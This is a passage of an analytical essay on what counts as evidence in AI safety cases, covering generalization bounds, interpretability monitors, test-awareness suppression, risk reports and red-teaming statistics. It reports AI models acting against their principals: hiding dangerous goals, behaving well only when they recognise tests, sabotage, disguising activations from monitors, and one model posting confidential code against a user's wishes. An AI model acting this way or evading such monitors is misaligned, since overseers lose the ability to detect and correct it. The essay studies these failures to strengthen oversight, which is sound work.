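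In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed that error bounds based on uniform convergence can be vacuous even when a network makes few errors on new data. Uniform convergence is a guarantee that measured and true error rates are close for every network in some set at the same time. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed tasks on which trained networks do well, yet every bound of this type is close to 100%, even if the set includes only networks that training would actually produce. In one task, each training set has a counterpart that is just as likely to be drawn as a random sample, and the trained network gets nearly all of the counterpart wrong. A bound that covers all likely samples has to cover the counterpart too, which is why it is so high. The result concerns constructed tasks, so it doesn't rule out useful bounds elsewhere.

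### Bounds for language models

The complaint that all bounds for large networks are vacuous is out of date. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion weights, by restricting training to changes that compress extremely well, which makes C small. A follow-up, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), tuned the amount of compression to balance a shorter description against a higher error rate. It gave bounds for versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 models with each weight rounded to two bits. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* objects that such a guarantee holds for the rounded model and may not hold for the original. A developer who deploys the original needs the further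 premise that the two behave alike.

Researchers have since extended the method from whole models to small adjustments of existing ones. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives non-vacuous bounds for choosing a prompt instead of new weights. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, cover models trained on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They train a model in the normal way, then train a second copy to imitate it while changing as little as a single number. The bound penalizes only the second model's change, however elaborate the search that led to it. It guarantees accuracy within 6–11% of measured accuracy and 9–51% above the base model's. The second models keep 84–97% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. The theorem does not cover live software tools that change between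 training and deployment.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) give the bounds closest to a safety case in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They adapted five guardrail models, judges that companies use to block harmful outputs, to four sets of labelled conversations, the largest of which, BeaverTails, has 300,567 examples. LoRA, the standard method of adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, which here took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to describe. The paper's most compact version learns as little as one number for each of a model's 32 layers, rounds each number to two bits, and stores one shared 16-bit scale, for a total of 80 bits. The original guardrail adds no bits because it was fixed beforehand.

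The formula above, with δ = 0.05, shows how much this matters:

| Judge | Bits charged | Examples | Margin added to measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA, longest description | 28 million | 300,567 | 568 points |
| Ordinary LoRA, shortest description | 0.8 million | 300,567 | 96 points |
| Compact add-on | 80 | 300,567 | 1.1 points |
| Compact add-on | 80 | 792 | 20.6 points |
| Any judge, tested on fresh examples | 0 | 10,000 | 1.2 points |
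| Any judge, tested on fresh examples | 0 | 200 | 8.7 points |

Lamb and colleagues use a sharper formula. They report that on BeaverTails the bound on the error rate falls from 100% with ordinary LoRA to between 16.9% and 22.6% with the compact add-on. So a developer can state, with 95% confidence, that the best of these judges mislabels at most about one conversation in six.

This is a real guarantee about a model with billions of weights, and its assumptions are unusually clear. The conversations the judge classifies must come from the same source as the examples, produced by the same model with the same settings and system prompt. The paper notes that the guarantee no longer applies if any of these change. An attacker who finds a type of message the judge misclassifies and sends only that type also changes the source. The original guardrail must also be independent of the examples, so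 someone has to check that its makers never trained it on BeaverTails, which has been public since 2023. The bound counts missed threats and false alarms equally, whereas a safety case needs the rate of missed threats.

Even if all these conditions hold, the last two rows of the table cast doubt on what the bound adds. Setting aside 10,000 of the 300,567 examples for testing gives about the same margin as the bound, and does so for any judge, including the ordinary LoRA judges, whose test error was 2.1 to 6.7 points lower than the compact ones'. With only 792 examples, setting aside 200 still gives a smaller margin than the compression bound, though it leaves a quarter fewer for training. A sharper formula is available for fresh examples too. A developer who has run the plain test could delete the compression bound from the safety case and lose almost nothing. Lamb and colleagues' second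 reason for their approach is that a test on fresh examples doesn't show why some judges generalise better than others. They found that the length of the add-on's description predicts the tightness of the bound better than the size of the underlying model does. That finding is useful to scientists, but it doesn't make the judge safer to deploy.

### A certificate made of features

The same problem is easier to see in a bound built from a model's internals. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) measure a language model's complexity by the number of sparse-autoencoder features that activate across a dataset. If P of the m features in the dictionary are ever active, the complexity is P ln(em/P), roughly the logarithm of the number of ways to choose P features from m. The bound applies to a version of the model that uses the autoencoder's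 reconstructions in place of its real activations, and it includes an allowance for the difference this makes.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tried the certificate on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and on Gemma-2B, a larger one from Google. With about 50,000 evaluation samples it became non-vacuous, meaning that it guaranteed a lower loss than guessing every token at random. The researchers had fixed both the model and the autoencoder before the evaluation, so neither could have overfitted those samples, and Hoeffding's inequality applied directly. For a loss that can vary over 20 bits, 50,000 sequences would put Hoeffding's guarantee only about 0.11 bits above the measured loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that this plain bound would be tighter, but defend theirs on the ground that it links generalisation to the structure of the representations.

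As safety evidence, the features only weaken the guarantee, though a reader who sees "certificate" and "semantic" in the title might reasonably expect them to strengthen it. The paper also proposes a safety monitor, after finding that inputs such as random noise sharply increase the number of active features. This finding may be useful, but it comes from an experiment and does not depend on the theorem.

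A simpler check is to compare bounds with measured errors. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) did this for several bounds and found that one published in 2018 was consistently violated in its tests. Either the theorem was wrong, its assumptions didn't hold, or the numbers put into it were wrong. Only a comparison with data could reveal this. The 2026 paper's own bounds held, but became looser as networks got deeper.

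### What conference reviewers check

Peer review may not have settled these questions for a safety case writer. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, rejects any paper submitted without a completed checklist. Under item 3 of the 2026 checklist, authors must say whether each theoretical result comes with "the full set of assumptions and a complete (and correct) proof", but not whether the assumptions are true of the systems that the paper discusses.

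The checklist comes closest to that question in its guidance for item 2, on limitations, which says authors should point out strong assumptions, consider how these "might be violated in practice", and explain what would follow. This advice is useful because a paper that followed it closely would give a safety reviewer a list of defeaters. But it does not ask for evidence that the assumptions hold, and authors may answer "no" to any item if they justify it.

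NeurIPS tells reviewers of theory papers to treat correctness as the primary criterion. Reviewers should weigh the assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature, and shouldn't penalise a paper for having no experiments. These rules are sensible for a scientific conference, but they allow a theorem to pass review when it relies on a standard assumption that no deployed system satisfies.

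### What the theorems are good for

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent defence of theory in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They accept much of the criticism, agreeing that networks train and generalise better than classical theory can guarantee or explain, and that theory still plays little part in everyday practice. They reply that the subject has changed from a mathematical study of what is possible into an empirical science, which they call learning mechanics. Its practitioners favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds, and they test those predictions by experiment. They use idealised cases, such as networks with no nonlinear steps or with infinitely wide layers, as physicists use the harmonic oscillator. These cases are unrealistic, but they can be solved exactly and suggest what to look for in real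 systems.

Simon and colleagues respond to the objection that decades of effort have produced no theory. They argue that major sciences have usually taken decades, and that researchers only recently acquired networks worth explaining. They also respond to the objection that language models are too complicated, arguing that partial theories already help. Theory tells developers how to carry settings such as the learning rate over from a small model to a large one, which saves them an expensive new search.

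An older version of this defence appears in the comments under Langford's list of flaws. One commenter pointed out that support vector machines and boosting, two of the most successful methods of their time, first appeared at theory conferences. Someone replied by questioning how much credit theory deserved for support vector machines, since their main ideas already existed, and added that learning theory had not yet had an influence comparable to that of Newton's or Maxwell's work in physics. The commenter still has a point about boosting, because theorists asked whether many weak predictors could combine into a strong one, proved that they could, and produced a method that people used for decades.

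But somebody who wants to know whether a particular boosted classifier detects tumours will test the classifier rather than consult that theorem. The theorem was useful because it led people to a good method, which they could then test without the theorem. An idealised theorem can be useful in this way even if its assumptions are false, because experiments will expose any bad suggestion, though some work will be wasted. If a rule for setting the learning rate is wrong, for example, the training run goes badly and the developer notices.

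This kind of correction is harder to make in a safety case. Writers use theorems where testing is inadequate, as with rare events or a model that might behave differently once deployed, so a false assumption may go unnoticed until it causes harm. An emphasis on average behaviour also suits safety cases poorly, because a theory might predict a model's average error to three decimal places without helping to estimate the risk of an event with a yearly probability of one in ten million.

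Learning mechanics could contribute to safety in a less direct way. Simon and colleagues want it to establish when the assumptions behind the study of networks' internals hold, including the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. The pharmacy's developer could use such a result to identify which kinds of training data are likely to produce a misleading concealment probe, and so decide where to test it. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself, so the developer would still have to run those tests and put the results in the safety case.

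## The view that inspecting a model's internals is evidence even without proof

Measurements inside a network can support a safety case even if no theorem connects them to the case's conclusion. Researchers who hold this view expect that a model with a hidden dangerous goal would probably look different inside from a model without one, so a careful search that finds nothing should make a reviewer somewhat more confident that the model has no such goal. How much more confident depends on how likely the search was to find the goal if it existed, and most of the disagreement is about that likelihood.

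### A safety case built on features

The most explicit plan for such a safety case is in Roger Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. ASL-4 (AI Safety Level 4) was Anthropic's label for models that could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by acting on their own. Such a model might also be able to sabotage the tests and monitoring meant to keep it safe. Grosse offered the sketches as hypothetical examples, not as company policy. He thought a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety was probably infeasible, so he aimed for arguments that other people could check.

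One of the sketches relies on interpretability, the study of what a network computes internally. Its central claim is that the model can't sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without triggering a monitor on its features, and the developer would have to establish this in several steps. After an alert, staff would examine the whole session.

Researchers would first train a sparse autoencoder, or something similar, and pick out features "of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. They would find these by having an AI model label the features and by checking which ones become active when they instruct or perturb the model under study to misbehave. They would then switch these features off in model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave, and check that the misbehaviour stops. They would also turn features up and down to learn whether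 the model acts differently when it represents a situation as a test. Finally, a red team would build misaligned models designed to evade all these checks, and a blue team would try to catch them.

After release, the developer would withdraw the model and return to a weaker one if high-concern features activated more than a handful of times. The developer would also have to avoid training the model against those features, since that could teach it to misbehave without activating them.

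The switching-off step is not enough to establish the central claim. If it stops the misbehaviour in ten model organisms, it shows that the feature was necessary in those ten, but the claim covers every act of sabotage the real model could commit. Some of those acts could use other features, or mechanisms missing from the dictionary, and sparse autoencoders do miss things. The sketch also assumes that a model couldn't work out unaided how to disguise its own activations. Grosse noted that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption, and that he had no clear idea how to do so.

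Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, raised a difficulty with finding the features. High-concern features must almost never activate in ordinary use, or the withdrawal rule would shut the model down at once. But a sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in its training data. The developer therefore has to look elsewhere, perhaps in the model before its safety training, or in transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model didn't write. Prompting the model to misbehave probably isn't enough, because a model fit for release shouldn't take catastrophic actions even when someone tells it to. The argument must then assume that a feature found in one of these ways will also activate when the released model does something catastrophic of its own accord. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could gather evidence that this is likely, but would struggle to become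 highly confident of it.

He was more hopeful about features that matter only in some contexts. A model may lie harmlessly while playing a shady car salesman, and researchers could use such conversations to find a deception feature. They could then check whether it activates when the model assures a programmer that code with a hidden backdoor is safe. Someone who had worked on the sketch replied that finding high-concern features was an open problem and might not be achievable. A workable rule might have to combine features. For example, it could raise an alarm when "intent to carry out a harmful plan" is active and features that attribute the thought to a fictional character are not. This would reduce false alarms, but each added condition depends on another feature being labeled correctly.

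Grosse also acknowledged that model organisms may not resemble misalignment that arises on its own, and concluded that none of his sketches "fully succeeds". But a monitor can be useful even if it falls well short of the central claim. If it caught four out of five sabotage attempts, and the developer acted on every alarm in time, it would remove most of the risk from such attempts.

### What behaviour can't rule out

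In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers can't meaningfully predict a model's unintended behaviour without understanding the mechanisms behind it, so they struggle to rule it out. Nobody designs these mechanisms as a programmer designs ordinary software, because the network acquires them in training. Developers can find many faults by interacting with a model, but not deceit, because a deceptive model would try to give the same answers as a harmless one. Amodei compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He adds that opacity makes it hard to gather solid evidence that the danger exists, which may be why opinion about it is so polarised.

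Amodei hoped for a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to detect problems such as a tendency to deceive or seek power, and he expected such scans to become a key part of testing ASL-4 models. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei himself bet that a true "MRI for AI" would take five to ten years. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but he believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, researchers had found at most about 3% of them. He noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had interpretability efforts, and urged both to invest more.

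Amodei is right that behavioural evidence has a gap, but this doesn't show that interpretability can fill it. Doctors trust MRI because surgeons and pathologists have confirmed its findings in many patients. The closest equivalent Amodei describes is an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams looked for it. More than one team found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. The result is encouraging, but the sample is small, and some researchers would discount internal evidence altogether until it improves predictions of behaviour.

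### What a search that finds nothing is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a clean result should change a reviewer's mind. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has a hidden dangerous goal, and let d be the probability that the search would find such a goal if it were there. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability of a hidden goal after a clean result is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

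For a reviewer who starts at 5%, the results are as follows:

| Chance that the search would find the goal (d) | Probability of a hidden goal after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 70% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 0.05% |

A search can therefore be load-bearing without coming anywhere near proof. But if d is zero, the search is decorative, however sophisticated its methods.

Estimating d is difficult. Researchers can plant goals in models and count how often a search finds them, but planted goals may be easier to find than natural ones. The estimate also has to apply to models that have already passed the behavioural tests. A model that can fool those tests may also be unusually hard to read from the inside, in which case the two kinds of evidence overlap and inspection adds less than it seems to.

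### From no inspection to several weeks of it

Anthropic's risk reports show how the weight of white-box evidence changed in practice. In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. The company described the report as "not currently load-bearing" under its scaling policy because Opus 4 was below the capability threshold at which the policy would require such an argument. The phrase is about the company's obligations, so it doesn't settle whether any particular piece of evidence supported the conclusion.

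White-box evidence played little part in Anthropic's safety case for Opus 4, because its audit made no significant use of tools that examine a model's internals. The case relied instead on monitoring and on evidence that the model was unreliable at long tasks, was poor at concealment, and showed no consistent dangerous goals in its behaviour. Anthropic added that if it had not already deployed similar models, it would have worried more that Opus 4 was hiding its abilities, and would have hoped to rely more on evidence from internals. It also expected such tools to offer firmer assurance once models could deliberately undermine their evaluations.

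In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Samuel Bowman (2025) found the traditional plan for a safety case inadequate for current models. That plan was to argue separately that a model is unable to do harm, that it has no tendency to, or that it can't get past its controls. The pilot safety case therefore combined partial evidence of all three kinds. An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog defends the same strategy by comparing safeguards, including interpretability audits, to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. An inconclusive inspection can still be useful in an argument like this, but it becomes harder to tell how much the conclusion depends on it.

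By February 2026, interpretability researchers had spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of Claude Opus 4.6 for Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, working partly by hand and partly with semi-automated AI agents. Their work supported the claims that the company's alignment assessment had found no evidence that the model consistently pursued dangerous goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. Anthropic acknowledged that it didn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive verdict from those alone, and compared this to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out deception in people either.

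The company also thought it "likely, though not certain" that the researchers would have caught misaligned goals that were active in a broad variety of contexts. It did not think they were likely to catch misalignment that appeared only in contexts they hadn't studied. If "likely" means about 70%, a clean result cuts a 5% suspicion of pervasive misalignment to 1.6%. For misalignment with a rare trigger, the chance of detection, d, may be close to zero, in which case the same result would barely lower the suspicion.

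One experiment gives some support to the more optimistic estimate. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden fault and worked hard to make the fault difficult to discover, but investigators still identified it. However, the model was Claude Haiku 3.5, which is much weaker than Opus 4.6, and the investigators also used behavioural methods, so the experiment doesn't give a value of d for interpretability alone.

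### Hiding the test from the model

Anthropic says the biggest challenge in assessing Opus 4.6 was the possibility that the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests. Reading transcripts isn't enough to rule this out, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic cautions on its blog.

The company's response was to interfere with the activations themselves. The general method starts with a direction v in activation space that represents awareness of tests. Researchers might obtain it by taking the average activations on texts about tests and subtracting the average on ordinary texts. While the model works through a scenario, they replace its activations h at a chosen layer with

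h − αv,

where the number α sets the strength of the suppression. They run the same scenarios with and without this change and compare how often the model misbehaves. Anthropic derived its directions from several sources and ran most of the evaluations that mattered to the Opus 4.6 report both ways.

Suppose the pharmacy chain's assistant hides a drug interaction in 1 of 1,000 test conversations, but in 60 of 1,000 when the developer suppresses v. The developer should suspect that the assistant had been behaving well because it recognised the tests. But the increase could have another cause, since disturbing a network's activations can cause more errors in general. A fair comparison would also suppress random directions with the same strength.

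If the rate stays at 1 in 1,000, the assistant may not be hiding any misbehaviour. But v may represent talk about examinations rather than the assistant's own recognition of a test. The assistant may have other ways of recognising tests that v doesn't capture, or α may be too small to make a difference. The developer can only distinguish between these explanations by trying the method on a model known to misbehave when it thinks nobody is testing it.

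### METR's verdict on the Opus 4.6 report

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, and that the assessment had found no evidence of dangerous goals. The second claim is easy to accept because it only describes what the investigators found.

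METR was less convinced by the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't have hidden such goals. It marked its agreement as "Uncertain" and wrote that the evidence, taken together, did not strongly support the claim. It expected models to recognise artificial scenarios, and found the results not very informative without further study of how often this happened and how it changed the model's behaviour. METR didn't assess the interpretability investigation separately, so its doubts apply to the assessment as a whole. After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two of its significant objections, neither of which concerned hidden goals, but in its second review it still recommended a deeper investigation of test awareness.

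These doubts mattered for three of the eight pathways to catastrophe that Anthropic considered: deliberately poor work on safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and sabotaging decisions in major governments. For each of the eight, Anthropic rated how far the model's lack of harmful inclinations reduced the risk, and white-box evidence counted only as part of that rating. Anthropic rated this factor "strong" for these three pathways. METR fully agreed with Anthropic's conclusions on the other five but only "mostly" agreed on these three. It said that relying on the alignment assessment weakened these three conclusions, because the assessment wasn't sensitive enough.

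METR added that it was more confident in its overall conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It might well have reached the same conclusion without the white-box evidence, so its agreement with Anthropic can't count as an endorsement of that evidence.

### The missing direct evidence

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that suppressing test awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. Suppression had only limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, the behaviours that matter most for sabotage.

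Anthropic concluded that test awareness was unlikely to have undermined its assessment, for two main reasons. The more important was that it had monitored the model's use inside the company, where the model was doing real work and had no test to recognise. Ordinary work rarely includes extreme or adversarial situations, so for those Anthropic relied on its audits. The suppression results were some evidence that the model wasn't behaving well merely because the audits looked artificial.

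Anthropic then admitted that it had no direct evidence that suppression "would reliably detect such misalignment were it to be present". It cited earlier work, including a 2025 paper by Hua and colleagues, as some support for the method in general, but nobody had shown that this evidence applied to Anthropic's own settings. Anthropic also had not used suppression in its most realistic audits, in which Mythos Preview worked with real software tools on isolated computers.

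In terms of the formula, Anthropic ran the search and got a fairly clean result without knowing d. The result still has some value, because the experiment could have produced a large rise in deception, which would have been alarming. But a reviewer can't say how much the result should reduce suspicion until someone has shown that suppression exposes hidden misbehaviour in a comparable model. This uncertainty matters most in extreme situations, where Anthropic has little evidence from real use.

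Positive findings are easier to use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the evidence on Mythos Preview, describes episodes in which the model took drastic steps, such as posting confidential code publicly against the user's wishes. Features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes, even when the model's written reasoning left it unclear whether it understood what it was doing. The summary concludes that the model knew its actions were deceptive, but this conclusion holds only if the features are labeled accurately. Even without accepting it, a developer has good reason to investigate the activations, because an unnecessary investigation does much less harm than a missed warning.

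In its April update, Anthropic also proposes defining the coherence of a model's misalignment as the fraction of possible inputs that would elicit misaligned computations, as judged by someone with perfect interpretability. The definition looks formal, but Anthropic calls it a heuristic and says in a footnote that even perfect interpretability might not always settle whether a piece of reasoning counts as misaligned.

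Nobody can measure this fraction, but it helps to explain why audits find some problems more easily than others. If the fraction is f and an audit draws n inputs at random, the chance of including at least one that elicits misalignment is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With 10,000 inputs, the audit is practically certain to include one if f is 1%, but has only about a 1% chance if f is one in a million. Even then, the auditors would have to recognise what they had found. Real audits deliberately search for trouble, so they may do better than random sampling. The definition clarifies the problem but adds no evidence that the model is safe.

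### A risk equation without numbers

By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic gave more weight to what its models had done than to any reassurance it had from inspecting their internals.

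*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) outlines the argument of Anthropic's new Risk Report, which covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. Anthropic now expresses the risk as an equation that divides expected harm into harm from known misalignment, from unknown misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour, and from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Each part is a product of factors that roughly represent how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it could lead to, and how likely the safeguards are to fail.

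Most of these factors have values such as "low" and "very low", which can't be multiplied, so the equation doesn't measure how low the total risk is. It is still useful as a checklist, because a reviewer can see which claim supports each factor and what would follow if that claim were false.

According to the outline, the report's most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight. This claim isn't a factor in the equation, but several factors receive low values because Anthropic has not observed the misbehaviour in question, which is good evidence only if the models couldn't have concealed it. Anthropic also says it has stress-tested its alignment assessment and believes the assessment is robust against test awareness. The outline doesn't separate white-box evidence from the rest of that assessment.

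Inspection could contribute most by supporting the claim that a model is unable to conceal misbehaviour. A clean record can't show this, because a skilled concealer would have one too. White-box evidence could help, provided that models can't also disguise their activations, but Grosse left that premise unjustified in 2024.

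## The view that internal evidence must show up in behaviour to count

*To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* is an essay from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. It predicts that an alarm raised by inspecting a model's activations would achieve little if nobody could find anything wrong with what the model had done, because people with the power to withdraw the model would want to see it misbehave before acting.

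In the essay's main example, researchers have trained an add-on to read a model's activations and honestly report what the model predicts will happen. The add-on warns that a proposed action would have very bad consequences and that this is unlikely to be an accident. Even after an explanation, nobody can see how the action would cause harm. Redwood Research doubts that such a warning would lead to a drastic response, however strong the theory and experiments behind the method. It has the same doubt about a deception probe that gives higher scores when researchers offer the model a fake chance to escape. A theorem about activations would presumably have no more effect, since a company's board can't easily check a proof either.

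Redwood Research thinks internal and behavioural evidence together might be enough if researchers could read malign reasoning in a model's activations and that reasoning predicted what the model went on to do. Redwood also allows that internal evidence could help people interpret an act of sabotage they had already seen, though only as a minor part of the argument.

### Persuading people and giving them a reason

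The essay's claim is about what persuades people, not whether the add-on's warning is a good reason to think the model dangerous. In the discussion under *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, one commenter wrote that internal evidence can still help people who want correct beliefs, even if it convinces few others, and the essay's author agreed. The removal test concerns justified confidence, so the claim about persuasion doesn't make internal evidence decorative.

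The two questions are harder to separate in a safety case, because reviewers have to check the evidence for themselves. If they can't tell a sound reading of the activations from a mistaken one, the reading shouldn't raise their confidence much. But they could check the instrument's track record without understanding each reading. Another commenter compared this to electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of electrical activity in the brain. Certain EEG patterns have proved to be early warnings, so doctors sometimes treat patients who show them but have no outward symptoms.

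The evidence for the claim about persuasion is thin. One commenter thought the claim was probably right but based on little more than a hunch, and suggested looking at how governments came to act on tobacco, climate change and CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. The CFC case may count against Redwood Research's view, because governments acted on measurements and atmospheric chemistry that few politicians could have checked. Alarming behaviour also does not always produce a response. Commenters disagreed about whether it made any difference that Google's Gemini chatbot told a user to kill himself, until one reported that policy people in Europe cite the incident.

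The burden of proof also differs. As another commenter pointed out, making a safety case is a different task from convincing the world that a model is scheming, meaning that it deliberately works against its developer's safety measures. A reviewer of a safety case presumes the system is unsafe, so an unexplained alarm can count against approval even if it would never justify a public accusation. If the pharmacy assistant's concealment probe fires on an answer that looks harmless, no regulator will ban the assistant because of that alarm. But a developer who cited low probe scores as evidence of safety now has to address the alarm as a defeater.

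Redwood Research suggests a further use, in which an internal alarm triggers a commitment that a company has already made, perhaps in a binding contract. An example would be Grosse's rule for withdrawing a model after more than a handful of high-concern activations. Because the company has already agreed what it must do, nobody has to persuade it to act after the alarm.

### From an alarm to a demonstration

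Much of the discussion was about whether anyone was doing the kind of research the essay criticized. One commenter doubted that any existing research aimed to produce internal evidence alone, and expected researchers to use what they learned from a model's internals to find an input that made it visibly misbehave. The commenter cited the precedent of an image classifier that mistakes a whale for a shark when someone adds a baseball to the picture. If a good probe for deceptive reasoning fired, investigators could follow up in the same way, and would either find something anyone could understand or learn that the alarm was false.

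The author agreed that this is a valuable use of internal methods, and the essay lists it as one. But the author had often heard people propose comparing probe scores on ordinary tasks with those on staged temptations, without a plan for finding bad behaviour afterwards. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the essay's title suggests.

Tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how changing a model's internals can expose misbehaviour. Its rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but rose to roughly 8% when researchers altered its activations to suppress its recognition of tests. People could read the resulting misbehaviour in transcripts.

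An investigator can also search too hard. Redwood Research warns that it may be possible to make any model look misaligned with enough optimisation. To make the demonstration fair, the investigator would report how much searching it took and run the same search on a model that nobody suspects of misalignment.

### Reliability

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he says he now thinks that arguments like Amodei's apply a stricter standard to behavioural tests than to interpretability.

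Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no independent record of what a network is computing to measure their progress against. Networks also seem to contain a long tail of messy special-case rules alongside their cleaner structure. To show that a model has no mechanism for deception, researchers would have to know how much of the model they need to understand, and Nanda asks whether 99% would be enough, or 99.99%. A capable model might also learn to make its computations hard for the tools to read.

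Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doesn't expect current lines of research to achieve that for superintelligent systems by any method, behavioural or internal. His argument therefore supports using both kinds of method, provided they fail in different cases, and doesn't support treating behaviour as the firmer standard. For example, if behavioural testing and internal inspection each miss half of all dangerous models, and their failures are independent, together they miss a quarter.

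### Judging a tool by what it can do

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published late in 2025, Nanda's team says it has moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and now measures its progress on proxy tasks. A proxy task gives objective feedback on an aim that researchers can't yet test directly. For example, one group trains a model to have a hidden goal, and another group tries to find out what it is. A proxy is good if success on it would change the researchers' minds about their progress towards the larger aim.

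The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly tracking how closely the autoencoders reproduced a model's activations for a given number of active features. It couldn't say how small the reconstruction error had to be, or what a smaller error would allow anyone to do. It learned far more by trying the autoencoders on tasks, and the results led the team to give this work lower priority.

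Its new standard is close to Redwood Research's. The team warns against validating a finding purely in interpretability's own terms. Finding a feature that appears to represent test awareness and affects the network's computation is weaker evidence than finding that a direction built from texts about tests makes the model blackmail more often. The team also tries simple methods first, such as reading the model's written reasoning. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise calls for tests on practical tasks against strong simple alternatives.

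A reviewer could apply this standard to a formal claim by asking what the theorem predicts about the model's behaviour, whether a test could contradict that prediction, and whether a method requiring less effort would have made the same prediction.

Some researchers object that the standard is bad for science. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers end up pursuing the task score instead of understanding. A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. These are reasonable worries about what to fund, but they don't help a developer who wants approval for a model now, because the developer can't cite an understanding that nobody has yet reached.

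More seriously, a proxy can be wrong. The DeepMind team's own example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and fail on a model that was really deceiving people.

Researchers may not have a sound benchmark for detecting deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that testing a detector requires cases that people can confidently label as strategic deception, and that researchers lack such cases. Strategic deception means acting to make others believe something false, as a poker player does when bluffing. An opossum plays dead by instinct, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. A model told to play a deceptive character may simply be following instructions.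 A prompt can also change what the model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie can be sincere.

The pharmacy's developer, who trained a probe on transcripts with instructions to conceal, has this difficulty. Smith and colleagues suggest varying the situation to see what the behaviour depends on. The developer could tell the assistant that a pharmacist will read every answer, then check whether the concealment stops. If it stops, the assistant may be taking account of what other people will find out. Smith and colleagues stress that the labelling problem also affects behavioural methods, such as asking a model follow-up questions to catch it lying.

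### One bad act and many good ones

Behavioural evidence is much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* considers a developer who searches hard for inputs that make a model misbehave. The developer wants to block 95% of scheming models and no more than 10% of harmless ones. At those rates, a harmless model passes with probability 0.9 and a scheming one with probability 0.05, so a pass is 18 times as likely from a harmless model. The essay rounds this ratio, called a Bayes factor, to 20.

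Evidence that reduces the odds of scheming by a factor of 18 would lower a 20% suspicion to 1.4%. Redwood Research thinks a clean result might reduce the odds by a factor of 2, which would leave the suspicion at 11%, and that even a factor of 10 would be very hard to reach. A clean result from a method that is right 90% of the time, on both scheming and non-scheming models, reduces the odds by a factor of only 9.

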